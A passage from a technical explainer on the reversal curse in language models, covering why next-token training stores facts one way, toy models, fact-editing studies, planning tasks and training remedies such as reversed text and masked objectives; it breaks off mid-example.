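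Models trained on ordinary web text can have the same problem. Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, most of them on a trillion tokens, and tested them on a two-hop question in seven short sentences. Three sentences gave people's birth years, three each said that someone else was born in the same year as one of those people, and the last asked for the birth year of one of these other people. Guessing randomly among the three years would score 33.3%.

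Almost every model scored within five percentage points of the one-third accuracy expected from guessing. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%. If such a model followed the link between the two people in a fraction p of cases and guessed in the rest, then p + (1 − p)/3 = 0.5, so p is about a quarter. Most of this advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text.

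These were base models, trained only to predict the next token of web text, and they had to answer immediately without any solved examples. GPT-3 had three solved examples in the reversal test, so the conditions differed. But Allen-Zhu also tried other wordings, answer formats and kinds of fact, with similar results. Detkov and colleagues tested much larger models, which answered every two-hop question correctly when the facts were in the prompt, so models can evidently acquire the skill with more or different training.

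Size doesn't seem to explain why the 8-billion-parameter models failed either. In Allen-Zhu's earlier experiments on artificial data, a transformer with fewer than 100 million parameters quickly became almost perfect at following chains of facts in its prompt. This smaller model had an extra component that mixes information between neighbouring tokens, but so did some of the larger models that failed. The main difference was that its training data contained many examples of the task. Allen-Zhu therefore recommends including such examples early in pretraining.

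The prompt test is a convincing control for reversal because even the smallest GPT-3 model passed it. But on two-hop questions, a small model that fails to combine two facts from its weights may also be unable to combine them in its prompt, so researchers need to test both before attributing the failure to how the model stored the facts.

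## Why does next-token training store a fact in one direction?

Suppose a training corpus contains only the sentence "Barrington directed *Journey*", with each word a single token. A model reaches the lowest possible loss, zero, by predicting each word with probability 1. Its predictions after "The director of *Journey* is" don't affect the loss, because those words never occur in the corpus. A model that continues with "Hawthorne" or nonsense can therefore have the same loss as one that continues with "Barrington". The same is true of a larger corpus, as long as the film never comes before its director.

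This argument shows that a model can fit its training text perfectly without storing the reverse of a fact. A model that does store the reverse fits the text equally well, so the argument doesn't show which of the two training will produce. That depends on how each update changes the weights.

### One training step in numbers

The simplest language model is a lookup table. Take four tokens, a1, a2, b1 and b2, and let W[x, y] be the model's score for y coming straight after x. The model turns the scores in row x into probabilities:

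p(y | x) = exp(W[x, y]) / Σ_z exp(W[x, z])

All the scores start at zero, so each of the four tokens has a probability of 0.25 whatever came before. Now train the model on the pair a1 → b1. The gradient tells us how the loss responds to each score, and one update changes the scores in row a1 as follows:

change in W[a1, y] = learning rate × (target − p(y | a1))

The target is 1 for b1 and 0 for the other three tokens. With a learning rate of 1, one training step raises the score for b1 by 0.75 and lowers each of the others by 0.25. The probability of b1 after a1 is then e^0.75 / (e^0.75 + 3e^−0.25), or about 0.48. After ten steps it is 0.92.

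The probability of a1 after b1 is still exactly 0.25. It depends only on the scores in row b1, which have zero gradient because the loss on a1 → b1 doesn't depend on them. More training steps or a higher learning rate wouldn't change this.

Training on a fact in one direction can also raise its score in the reverse direction if the model computes scores differently. Suppose each token has a single vector, and the score for y after x is the dot product of their vectors (multiply the matching entries and add the results). The vectors start with length 1 and at right angles to one another, so each token scores 1 with itself and 0 with the others. One step on a1 → b1, again with a learning rate of 1, moves the vectors of a1 and b1 towards each other and raises the score for b1 after a1 from 0 to 0.87. A dot product is the same in either order, so the score for a1 after b1 also rises to 0.87.

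| Model | b1 after a1, before the step | b1 after a1, after it | a1 after b1, before the step | a1 after b1, after it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup table | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shared vectors | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

With shared vectors, the reverse probability rises, but less than the forward one because the score of b1 with itself also goes up. The two models saw the same example and used the same kind of loss, so the failure requires both an objective with no term for the reverse and a model that uses separate weights for the forward and reverse predictions.

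The drawback of symmetric scores is that a model using only them would score "director of" and "of director" the same. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) warn that a symmetric loss function might similarly lead a model trained on "John is tall" to learn "tall is John".

Transformers lie somewhere between the two toy models. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) call the two kinds of storage associative and geometric memory. In associative memory, the score for v after u is uᵀWv, where the matrix W holds the facts and can score the two orders differently. In geometric memory, the score is the dot product uᵀv, and the vectors hold the facts. When the researchers trained transformers to memorize the links in a graph, the vectors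 came to reflect the structure of the whole graph, including relations between points that never appeared together.

In their main experiments, on large graphs, Noroozizadeh and colleagues had to train on every link in both directions to avoid the reversal curse, although they think smaller graphs may not need this. A model that stored links only in the geometry of its vectors should be able to reverse them easily. So a transformer can apparently arrange its vectors in a meaningful way and still store links in a form that works mainly in one direction.

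### A proof for simple models

Zhu and colleagues proved that training produces this one-way storage in two simplified models. The first is a bilinear model, which uses the associative score xᵀΘy. Each token has a fixed random vector, and training adjusts only the matrix Θ. The training set contains pairs, such as authors and their books, in both orders, except for one pair that appears in only one order. The model is tested on that pair's missing order.

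Let L(t) be the training loss at time t and L_rev(t) the loss on the missing order. With high probability, at every point in training,

L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

Here ε can be any number between 0 and 1, provided the token vectors have enough entries, and a smaller ε requires more entries. If ε is 0.01, the training loss could fall to a thousandth of its starting value while the loss on the missing order stayed above 93% of its starting value. This is because random vectors with many entries are almost at right angles to one another. An update for one pair therefore hardly changes the score of any other, so the model behaves much like the lookup table.

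The theorem assumes that Θ starts small and random, or that earlier training has left the model with a roughly even spread of probabilities on the new pairs. The second case resembles fine-tuning on invented facts. In experiments, the vectors needed far fewer entries than the proof requires.

The other model is a one-layer transformer trained on three-token sentences of the form "A → B" and "B ← A", where the arrows stand for a relation and its inverse. Many pairs appear in both forms and the rest in only one. Zhu and colleagues prove that the model eventually completes the sentences it has seen with probability close to 1. For the missing sentences, the probability of the right answer never exceeds 1/M, where M is the vocabulary size, so the model does no better than a uniform guess.

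This proof needs stronger assumptions. It assumes that each entity is a single token, the weights start at zero, and the last token in the input can't attend to itself. It also assumes that training directly adjusts one combined table of token-to-token scores, whereas a real transformer computes such scores by multiplying several matrices, and training adjusts those matrices.

The result depends heavily on two of these assumptions. First, the arrow is the last input token and can't attend to itself, so the prediction depends only on the entity before it. The model therefore can't use "←" as a signal to look up a fact backwards, however many examples of reversal it is trained on. Second, training adjusts each score separately, so the argument about row b1 holds exactly, and that row never changes if no training sentence begins with b1.

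A deeper transformer doesn't have these restrictions, so the theorem doesn't settle how it will behave. Zhu and colleagues trained a 24-layer model based on GPT-2 on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in only one. Averaged over ten runs, it did no better on the missing orders than uniform guessing. Its scores from one entity to another were large where training had included that order and close to zero where it hadn't. This is a toy experiment, with vocabularies of only 800 tokens, but the model could in principle have learned what the arrows meant from the 140 pairs given in both orders.

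The same analysis covers chains of facts. When the one-layer transformer learns "A → B" and "B → C" from separate sentences, its score for C after A does not rise. Zhu and colleagues prove that the probability of completing the chain in one step again stays at or below 1/M.

### Directed storage in language models

Research on how language models recall real facts supports this account. Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) builds on work by Geva and others, in which the first matrix forms a key and the second retrieves its value.

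"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" investigates where a model recalls a fact. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They then added random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle". Over 1,000 statements, this lowered the probability of the original answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then kept the noise but restored one internal vector at a time to its original value.

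Restoring the vector for the last token of the subject at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average. At this token, the feed-forward parts contributed up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Meng and colleagues conclude that the model retrieves facts in its middle feed-forward layers, as it processes the last token of the subject's name. Attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. The model would then be unable to retrieve a fact stored under Barrington's name when a question gives only her film.

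Meng and colleagues tested the idea by writing new facts into a model with ROME, one of the editing methods that Cohen and colleagues tested. ROME treats the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, W, as a memory that stores pairs of keys and values, so that W × key ≈ value. It computes the subject's key, finds a value that makes the model produce the new answer, and then makes the smallest suitable change to W so that the key retrieves that value. In tests on 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. But each edit works in only one direction. If an edit makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris, a second edit is needed to make it name the Space Needle as a landmark of Paris.

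This evidence is limited because the one-way effect comes partly from ROME's design, which takes the key from the subject and the value from the object. The noise experiment also measured recall only from subject to object. These results show that directed storage is enough to explain how GPT-2 answers forward questions, but they don't rule out another record that runs from object to subject.

In a sense, even a directed memory contains the reverse of a fact. Reading down column b1 of the lookup table, instead of along a row, would show that a1 has the highest score. Multiplying a value by the transpose of W, which swaps its rows and columns, would give something like the key. But the network only ever uses these matrices in one direction, so it has no quick way to retrieve this information.

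The key-value description doesn't depend on attention. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer, on the grounds that any matrix can work as a key-value memory. So replacing the transformer with another network that multiplies vectors by matrices wouldn't obviously remove the problem.

### Learning one way to split a probability

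The lookup table shows why a model might not learn the reverse of one fact. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, describe the failure more generally. A text of two tokens has a joint probability, the probability that both occur in those positions, and there are two ways to write it as a product:

p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) = p(x₂) × p(x₁ | x₂)

Each way of calculating a text's probability by predicting its tokens one at a time is called a factorization. A text of three tokens has six factorizations, one for each order of predicting the tokens, and a text of ten has more than 3.6 million. If the probabilities are consistent, all of them give the text the same probability. Next-token training adjusts only the left-to-right factorization, so the model's predictions in other orders may not agree with it. Kitouni and colleagues call this disagreement the factorization curse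 and treat the reversal curse as one case of it.

In principle, one can work out the reverse from the forward probabilities. After one training step, the lookup table gives b1 a probability of about 0.48 after a1 and 0.25 after each of the other three tokens. If all four tokens are equally likely to come first, the probability that a1 is the token before b1 is 0.48 / (0.48 + 3 × 0.25), or about 39%. This calculation requires trying every possible first token and comparing the results. A language model that answers immediately can't do this for thousands of names. The models that Chaudhry and colleagues trained to reason before answering did something similar when they proposed names and checked each one.

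This account predicts failures besides reversal. Models should have trouble with any question that gives a later part of a text and asks for an earlier part, and with any question that leaves out words that always came before the answer in training. Allen-Zhu and Li's models showed the second failure when they had to give a birth year without first giving the month and day.

It also predicts that training on every text backwards as well as forwards won't be enough. A model trained on reversed tokens learns to predict "Barrington" from the film, and then "Daphne" from "Barrington" and the film. To answer a question, it has to start with "Daphne", which it has never had to predict from the film alone. Kitouni and colleagues tested this using invented keys and values, each made up of several tokens. Left-to-right models scored 100% when asked for the value and 0% when asked for the key, whether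 or not they were also trained on the reversed texts.

They conclude that the curse is "an inherent failure of the next-token prediction objective". This seems too strong, since the model with shared vectors used the same objective and still improved in reverse. The objective leaves the other factorizations undetermined, so they depend on how the model shares its weights.

### When the correct answer gives too much away

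*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) makes a separate argument against next-token training. In teacher forcing, a model learns to predict each training token from the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else. The paper argues that these correct tokens can make most predictions so easy that the model never learns how to produce the answer by itself.

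Bachmann and Nagarajan study tasks where the model never learns to predict some tokens. This differs from the familiar complaint that errors accumulate in long answers. A model with a 1% chance of error on each token has about an 87% chance of making at least one mistake in 200 tokens, but it has still learned to predict each token well, and someone could check its work and correct it.

Their example is a graph in which several separate paths start at the same point. Suppose the paths are 4–8–2–7, 4–9–1–3 and 4–5–10–6. The prompt lists all the links in random order, then gives the start, 4, and the goal, 7. The answer is "4 8 2 7". The only hard choice is the 8, because three links lead away from 4 and the model has to trace the path back from 7 to choose correctly. In training, however, the model is given the correct 8 when it predicts the 2, so it only has to find the link that starts with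 8. It can likewise predict the 7 from the 2.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, it can learn how to trace a path only from the first choice, which gives it very little to learn from. If there were ten candidate procedures for each of five steps, the model would have to find the one correct combination among 100,000, and getting four steps right would bring it no closer to the right answer than getting none right.

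Researchers trained transformers and Mamba on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. With d paths, the models were right about 1/d of the time, the same as if they had chosen the first step at random. When given a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. But even models trained from scratch could solve the task when the training answers ran from the goal back to the start, because each step in that order is a simple lookup.

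Order matters here, as it does in reversal, but the two failures have different causes. In the reversal case, the loss has no term for naming Barrington after her film. Here, the model doesn't learn a general way to lower the loss on choosing the 8, even though that choice is trained directly. The facts are also in the prompt here, and models can usually reverse facts given in the prompt.

Later research has weakened the argument. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure, but also found it in models trained to produce only the first step after the start, where the cheat is impossible. So the cheat doesn't directly prevent the model from learning. The result still fits the claim that the model has too little to learn from, since a model trained only on the first step has no more to learn from than one that has mastered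 the cheat. But the layout of the prompt also mattered. On graphs with two to five paths, every run solved the task when the question came before the graph and the links of each path stayed together.

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) goes further and calls the original claim "unfounded, or at least extremely limited". Frydenlund found several small changes that let ordinary left-to-right transformers learn the task. In one, the links of each path appeared in order, though mixed with links from other paths. In another, he hid or replaced some of the answer's earlier tokens during training. He attributes the improvement to the model having to learn the task in smaller parts. If the 8 is hidden, the model has to trace part of the path back from the goal to predict the 2, and that tracing is also part of choosing the 8.

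These changes show that the failure depends on details of the task that have little to do with planning, so this one example isn't enough to support a claim about next-token training in general. But the changes worked less well as the graphs grew, so they don't show that next-token training can handle hard planning problems.

Training models to look further ahead has also had mixed results. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that on graphs with five paths of length five, models trained to predict several tokens at once did not reach perfect accuracy. Only a model that also learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens did. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) notes that results also differ because some researchers generate new graphs for every batch, while others reuse the same 200,000. It attributes the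 weaker scores of two competing methods in its own tests to the harder, fixed set.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained models to memorize the links of one very large graph of the same kind, instead of giving the links in the prompt. The models also learned the full paths to some of the graph's end points. Each test prompt gave only an end point whose full path had never appeared in training. Transformers and Mamba models found the path, including the hard first step, on graphs far larger than those they had failed on when the links were in the prompt.

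So next-token training can produce the planning ability that Bachmann and Nagarajan found missing, at least for one fixed graph with invented labels. In the same experiment, the models still needed training on every link in both directions. A model can solve the planning problem and still show the reversal curse, which is good evidence that the two are separate.

### Objective, architecture or data

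Researchers have blamed the reversal curse on the objective, the architecture or the data. Each explanation predicts that a different change would let models reverse facts.

| Proposed cause | Change that should help | Result so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective: training scores only left-to-right predictions | Another objective, with the same network and data | Helps in small experiments |
| Architecture: the network can't carry information backwards | Another network, with the same objective and data | Has not helped in the designs tested |
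| Data: the model hasn't seen enough reversed facts | More facts stated in both orders | Helps with those facts, but not with others |

The comparison by Kitouni and colleagues best separates the effect of the training objective from that of the network. Their main tests used different networks for different objectives, so it's unclear which made the difference. But they also ran the experiments with a single network for all the objectives, and the results were consistent with the main tests. Left-to-right training failed in reverse, while training the network to predict any part of a text from any other part succeeded. The reversal curse also persisted across the three network designs that Allen-Zhu and Li tried.

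A change of objective still doesn't fully explain the success. Jeon and colleagues point out a gap in the usual explanation for masked training, which hides some tokens and trains the model to fill them in. Hiding the name in "Barrington directed *Journey*" teaches the model to fill a blank that comes before the film. A question about the film's director requires a different prediction, because the blank comes after the film. The same objection applies to the factorization curse. A model could learn to predict the tokens of the training sentence in every order without ever predicting a name positioned after the film.

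Jeon and colleagues explain the transfer by the way a masked model shares its weights. In a one-layer model, the film's contribution to the score for "Barrington" is

α × Y[Barrington, Journey]

where α is how much attention the blank pays to the film and Y is a table of how strongly each token supports each possible answer. The positions of the words affect α but not Y. Training with the blank first raises this entry of Y, and the same entry then helps when the blank comes last, provided that enough attention still reaches the film. This holds for the relative position encodings common in current models. With older encodings that add a position to each token's vector, the support also depends on where the film stands, and the transfer is less certain. Masked training therefore needs suitable weight sharing, just as the dot-product model did.

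The order of the text decides which direction a model learns. *Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) argues that next-token training works the same way on a corpus and its mirror image. If every text ran backwards, the training problem would be the same apart from the relabelling of tokens and positions, and the model would presumably have a reversal curse in the opposite direction. The paper reports no experiments, but its argument fits the results of Berglund and colleagues, whose models failed to reverse description-first facts as well as name-first ones.

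The training data probably also explains some of the successes. After Kitouni and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on Wikipedia passages, it correctly answered 21% of forward questions and about 5% of reverse ones. Its reverse accuracy had been about the same at the start of fine-tuning, so it probably learned those answers from earlier training data that stated the facts in the reverse order.

A shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on data that showed almost every relation in both directions, and it still couldn't reverse the few it had seen in only one.

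## Which changes to training produce the missing inference?

Berglund and colleagues' models never had to predict Daphne Barrington's name after the title of her film. Later experiments suggest that a model reverses a fact only if training has made it predict the entity that came first in the original sentence. The obvious remedy is to add text in which the name follows the film. A developer can also keep the same text and change which tokens the model has to predict. A more recent proposal, the identity bridge, adds only sentences that seem to carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice."

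### Training on reversed text

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once as written and once reversed. They argue that collecting more text won't solve the problem, because the web mentions many facts only once and therefore in only one order. They tried several ways of reversing a text. Applied to "Daphne Barrington directed A Journey Through Time", three of them would give:

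| Method | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Word reversal | Time Through Journey A directed Barrington Daphne |
| Entity-preserving reversal | A Journey Through Time directed Daphne Barrington |
| Random segments | Through Time / directed A Journey / Daphne Barrington |

Token reversal works like word reversal, but on pieces of words. The model trains on all these versions from left to right with ordinary next-token prediction. Barrington's name now comes after the film, so training includes predicting the name from the film.

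The method of reversal matters a great deal. Golovneva and colleagues paired up invented entities whose names were two, three or five code words long. The training data gave every pair in one order and half of the pairs in the other as well, and the test asked for the missing reversals. The models got these percentages right:

| Training | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
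| Ordinary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Word reversal | 95.8 | 16.9 | 2.0 |
| Random segments of up to three words | 100.0 | 100.0 | 79.2 |
| Random segments of up to five words | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Entity-preserving reversal | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

A model trained with word reversal learns each name backwards and has to reverse it to answer. It can do this for two-word names but rarely for five-word names. Reversing the order of random segments works if the segments are long enough to contain a whole name.

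The same effect is starker with the 100,000 invented biographies from Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. Given all six facts about a person, a model trained with entity-preserving reversal produced the full name 99.0% of the time, while one trained with word reversal never did. When asked for only the last name, the word-reversal model was right 99.3% of the time and the entity-preserving model 0.3%. Each model could start only with the part of the name that came first in its reversed texts.

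No method helped when the question gave only a birth date. Entity-preserving reversal recovered 87.8% of full names from three facts, but none from the birth date alone. Golovneva and colleagues explain that the name comes near the end of a reversed biography, after all the other facts, so the model learns to predict it from all of them together rather than from just a birth date.

Read as ordinary English, the sentence produced by entity-preserving reversal means that the film directed Barrington. Golovneva and colleagues argue that reversed text is like a second language, which the model can recognize from its syntax. Kitouni and colleagues tested what happens when nothing marks the text as reversed. They trained models on chains of the form A → B → C and asked what came after B and what came before it. With unmarked reversed text, a model got just over half of these questions right and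 gave the entity from the wrong side 44% of the time. Adding simple markers around the reversed text raised accuracy to 100% in both directions.

In fine-tuning on invented celebrities, reversed text almost solved the problem. These were the results for Llama 2 7B, which had to produce whichever half of the fact had come first in the original text:

| Fine-tuning | Producing the name | Producing the description |
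| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Entity-preserving reversal | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| Random segments of up to 25 tokens | 99.0% | 70.0% |

Entity-preserving reversal probably did so little for descriptions because the software that finds entities keeps names whole but not descriptions.

### Reversal in pretraining

Golovneva and colleagues also pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters. They then gave each model the name of a celebrity's parent, asked it to name the child, and counted the question as correctly answered if any of ten attempts was right.

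| Pretraining | Correct in ten attempts | Average on nine standard benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 trillion tokens, forward only | 3.9% | 49.4% |
| 1 trillion tokens, forward only | 3.2% | 47.5% |
| 1 trillion tokens in both directions, mostly word reversal | 10.4% | 47.6% |
| 1 trillion tokens in both directions, random segments | 6.6% | 48.8% |

The "mostly word reversal" model used entity-preserving reversal for 5% of its text, because finding the entities in all of it would have taken too much computing time. It scored only 10.4%, but models this small knew few of the facts in either direction. None got more than 4.5% when asked for a celebrity's parent, which is the easier question. The test therefore shows that reversed text helps in pretraining, but not how much it would help a model that knew the facts well.

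The effect of reversal on benchmark scores depends on how much text the developer has. Reversal doubles the training text, so the models in the last two rows took as much computing as the model in the first, and they did slightly worse on the benchmarks. A developer with plenty of text would lose between 0.6 and 1.8 percentage points, while one who had run out of text would lose nothing and might gain a little.

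Pretraining in both directions didn't seem to teach models to reverse facts in general. When the models later learned about invented celebrities from text with entity-preserving reversal, the one pretrained in both directions recovered 78.3% of the names, compared with 85.0% for a model pretrained only on forward text with the same amount of compute.

### Keeping meaningful pieces together

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training*, first checked that order was what needed changing. They trained Llama 7B on 1,513 pairs of real celebrities and parents, using sentences such as "A's father is B", with the child always first. The model answered "Whose child is A?" correctly 92.5% of the time, even though the word "child" wasn't in its training sentences. Its accuracy was only 2.4% on "B is whose father?", which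 used a word it had been trained on but put the parent first. Putting five worked examples of reversed facts in the prompt hardly helped.

Training on sentences reversed token by token hardly helped either, with accuracy on the four reverse questions between 6% and 12%. So Guo and colleagues used a second language model, Vicuna-13B, to split each sentence into names and phrases. Each time a sentence came up in training, its pieces appeared in the original order, in reverse order or in a random order, with equal probability. Tags marked the reversed and shuffled versions.

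Accuracy on the same four questions rose to about 95%, and accuracy on the forward questions stayed above 94%. The model gave the right name for every description of the invented celebrities, up from none. Accuracy also rose from 3% to 87% on the instructions that put the answer before the question, which Berglund and colleagues' models had almost always failed to follow. Accuracy in the original direction fell from 100% to 90%.

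This method doesn't lengthen training, because each sentence appears in one version at a time. It does require running a 13-billion-parameter model over every training sentence, which is manageable for a few thousand sentences but would take a great deal of compute for a pretraining corpus.

The second model may not be necessary. Guo and colleagues found that splitting the instructions into pieces of five words gave only 52%, compared with 87% for pieces chosen by meaning. But five words was the longest fixed length they tried, and many questions are longer. Golovneva and colleagues recovered almost every name with random segments of up to 25 tokens. Perhaps all that matters is that the pieces are often long enough to hold a whole name, question or description.

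### Training on consequences the model writes itself

Training on reversed text can supply only reversals, whereas deductive closure training, a method from Akyürek and colleagues, is meant to cover everything that follows from a statement. A model takes a seed statement, such as a new fact, and generates other statements that the seed implies or contradicts. These can include reversals, answers to questions and conclusions that combine several facts. The method then estimates which statements are likely to be true and fine-tunes the model on those.

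To decide, the method uses the model's estimate of the probability that each statement is true. It then looks for the most probable set of true and false labels that is consistent with the implications and contradictions. Suppose the model gives the seed a probability of 0.6 and a statement that follows from it a probability of 0.2. The seed can't be true if the implied statement is false, so that labelling is ruled out. Labelling both true has a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, while labelling both false has a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The method therefore rejects both, even though the model gave the seed a probability above 0.5. If the developer already trusts the seed, the method keeps it and discards only the generated statements that conflict with it.

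Akyürek and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on judging claims about people, places and things. Accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.5% when the model trained on statements it had written itself, with no outside facts. Without the consistency check, accuracy reached only 77.5%, so the check accounted for about half of the improvement. With trusted seed statements, accuracy rose by 3% to 26% across three tests, one of which used the reversal data from Berglund and colleagues.

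Barrington's name becomes a prediction target under this method only if the model happens to write a sentence that puts her film first. Lampinen and colleagues' similar method makes this more likely, because its prompts include examples of reversal. Both methods require generating and checking new text for every fact, and this work grows with the number of consequences the developer wants the text to cover.

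### Predicting tokens in any order

Kitouni and colleagues leave the text as it is and change the loss. Instead of scoring predictions only from left to right, it averages over all orders:

loss = − average over σ of Σₜ log p(x_σ(t) | x_σ(1), …, x_σ(t−1))

Here σ is an order in which to predict the tokens, and σ(t) is the position of the t-th token predicted. Training doesn't need to go through every order, because we get the same average if we pick a rate between 0 and 100% at random, hide that share of the tokens, and train the model to predict them from the rest, with suitable weights on the loss.

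The random rate is essential. Google trained BERT, an older masked model, with a fixed 15% of tokens hidden. At that rate, a four-token name is completely hidden only about once in 2,000 times (0.15⁴), so the model can nearly always guess part of the name from the rest. With a random rate, the whole name is hidden one time in five. On the test with invented keys and values, where left-to-right training never recovered a key, accuracy was 21% forward and 22% in reverse with a fixed rate, and 100% in both directions with a random rate. The model trained with a random rate also answered every question about the chains A → B → C correctly, without confusing A with C.

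Random masking even made some progress on recalling names from birth dates, where training on reversed text had failed. Kitouni and colleagues used biographies of 10,000 invented people, and their model gave the right full name for 68% of birth dates. Random masking sometimes hides almost everything except the date, so the model practices predicting the name from the date. The comparison with reversed text isn't exact, because this dataset had a tenth as many people, so fewer of them shared a birth date.

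The model recalled birth dates from names perfectly long before it got good at recalling names from birth dates. Its recall of names kept improving over many more passes through the data. Kitouni and colleagues suggest that the delay may occur because useful combinations of hidden and visible tokens are rare.

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) also attributes the problem to the training objective. Its method, BICO, trains Llama to fill in blanks using the text on both sides. Guo and colleagues report that BICO recovers 68% of the invented celebrities' names but barely helps with their descriptions. On BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a text matches the expected wording, BICO's descriptions scored 21, compared with about 20 for ordinary fine-tuning and 84 for Guo and colleagues' own method.

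### Masked diffusion models

A masked diffusion model learns to restore a randomly chosen share of hidden tokens, much as in any-order training. To generate text, it starts with only blanks and fills in some at a time until none are left. Each prediction can use text on both sides. Nie and colleagues introduced LLaDA, an eight-billion-parameter model of this kind, in 2025. Jeon and colleagues cite reports by Nie and colleagues that such models are better at reversal than autoregressive ones.

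Hiding a name makes it a prediction target, but in its original position before the film. As Jeon and colleagues argue, the reverse question still benefits because both word orders use the same table Y of links between tokens. They also calculate what happens to the reverse loss when training takes a small step on the forward one. The effect through the film's column of Y is approximately

change in reverse loss = − η α_f α_r Σ_y (p_f(y) − t(y)) (p_r(y) − t(y))

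Here η is the learning rate, and α_f and α_r are the attention weights from the blank to the film in the forward and reverse sentences. The model gives answer y probability p_f(y) in the forward sentence and p_r(y) in the reverse, and t(y) is 1 for Barrington and 0 for every other answer. Both brackets are negative for Barrington and positive for every other answer, so every term in the sum is positive. The reverse loss therefore falls, although training never included the reverse sentence.

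This holds only for small steps and a one-layer model, and it ignores how training changes attention. It also doesn't say how far the reverse loss will fall. If the blank barely attends to the film in the reverse sentence, α_r is small and little transfers. That depends on how the model represents position, which Jeon and colleagues varied in a small experiment. Each sequence contained a lowercase letter, its uppercase partner and some filler, with the lowercase letter always first in training. The models then had to recover the lowercase letter when it came second. For sequences of ten tokens, the results were:

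| One-layer model | Forward | Reverse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Masked, learned position vectors added to tokens | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| Masked, RoPE | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| Masked, ALiBi | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Autoregressive | 99.8% | 0.0% |

RoPE, which most current models use, rotates the vectors that attention compares by an amount that depends on position. ALiBi only adds a number to the attention score based on distance, so how well two tokens match doesn't depend on their order. The first method mixes position into the stored information, and little of that information transfers. All three masked models were trained on the same data with the same objective, so their very different scores are good evidence that the objective alone doesn't produce reversal.

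Large masked models also reversed facts more often. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned five models on facts in one order and tested them in the other, using celebrities and their parents as well as T-REx, a collection of facts about entities. Reverse accuracy was as follows:

| Model | Type | Parent first in training | Child first in training | T-REx |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA 8B | masked | 48.3% | 43.7% | 81.5% |
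| Dream 7B | masked | 50.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | autoregressive | 15.9% | 6.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | autoregressive | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | autoregressive | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The masked models did somewhat worse in the direction they were trained on, answering 62% to 92% correctly, compared with 89% to 100% for the two Qwen models. The models also had different pretraining data, and because the celebrities are real, some of that data may have included a few of the facts in reverse. That could explain Llama's 15.9%, but it's unlikely to explain a gap this large and consistent. Jeon and colleagues suggest that Dream's results may have been less even because it began as an autoregressive model.

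The main drawback of this approach is that it requires a different kind of model. A developer can add reversed text to an existing training run, but turning a finished autoregressive model into a masked one takes a good deal of further training.

### Two theorems about the identity bridge

Ma and colleagues keep next-token training, the usual network and the original order of the facts, and add only sentences that link an entity to itself. They prove that this addition can be enough to produce the missing inference in a one-layer transformer.

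Suppose there are N couples, with N at least 2, and training states that aᵢ's husband is bᵢ. The model gives every possible answer a score. For an entity s and a relation r, the margin of the right answer over a wrong answer y is

h(s, r, y) = score(right answer | s, r) − score(y | s, r)

The model answers correctly if this is positive for every wrong y. The theorems describe the weights that training tends towards:

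- With only the forward facts, h(bᵢ, wife, aⱼ) = 0 for every other wife aⱼ. Bob's wife gets exactly the same score as everyone else's wife.
- With the forward facts and the bridge sentences "the name of aᵢ is aᵢ" and "the name of bᵢ is bᵢ", h(bᵢ, wife, y) > 0 for every wrong answer y.

The proofs rely on gradient descent's tendency to find matrices with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. These values measure the strength of the separate patterns that make up the matrix. Huang and colleagues used the same tendency to explain how a model applies "French" to a new resident of Paris.

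A matrix with four entries shows why this matters. It represents the part of the weights that distinguishes one couple from another, leaving out the relations:

| | Input: Alice | Input: Bob |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer: Alice | 0 | g |
| Answer: Bob | 1 | 0 |

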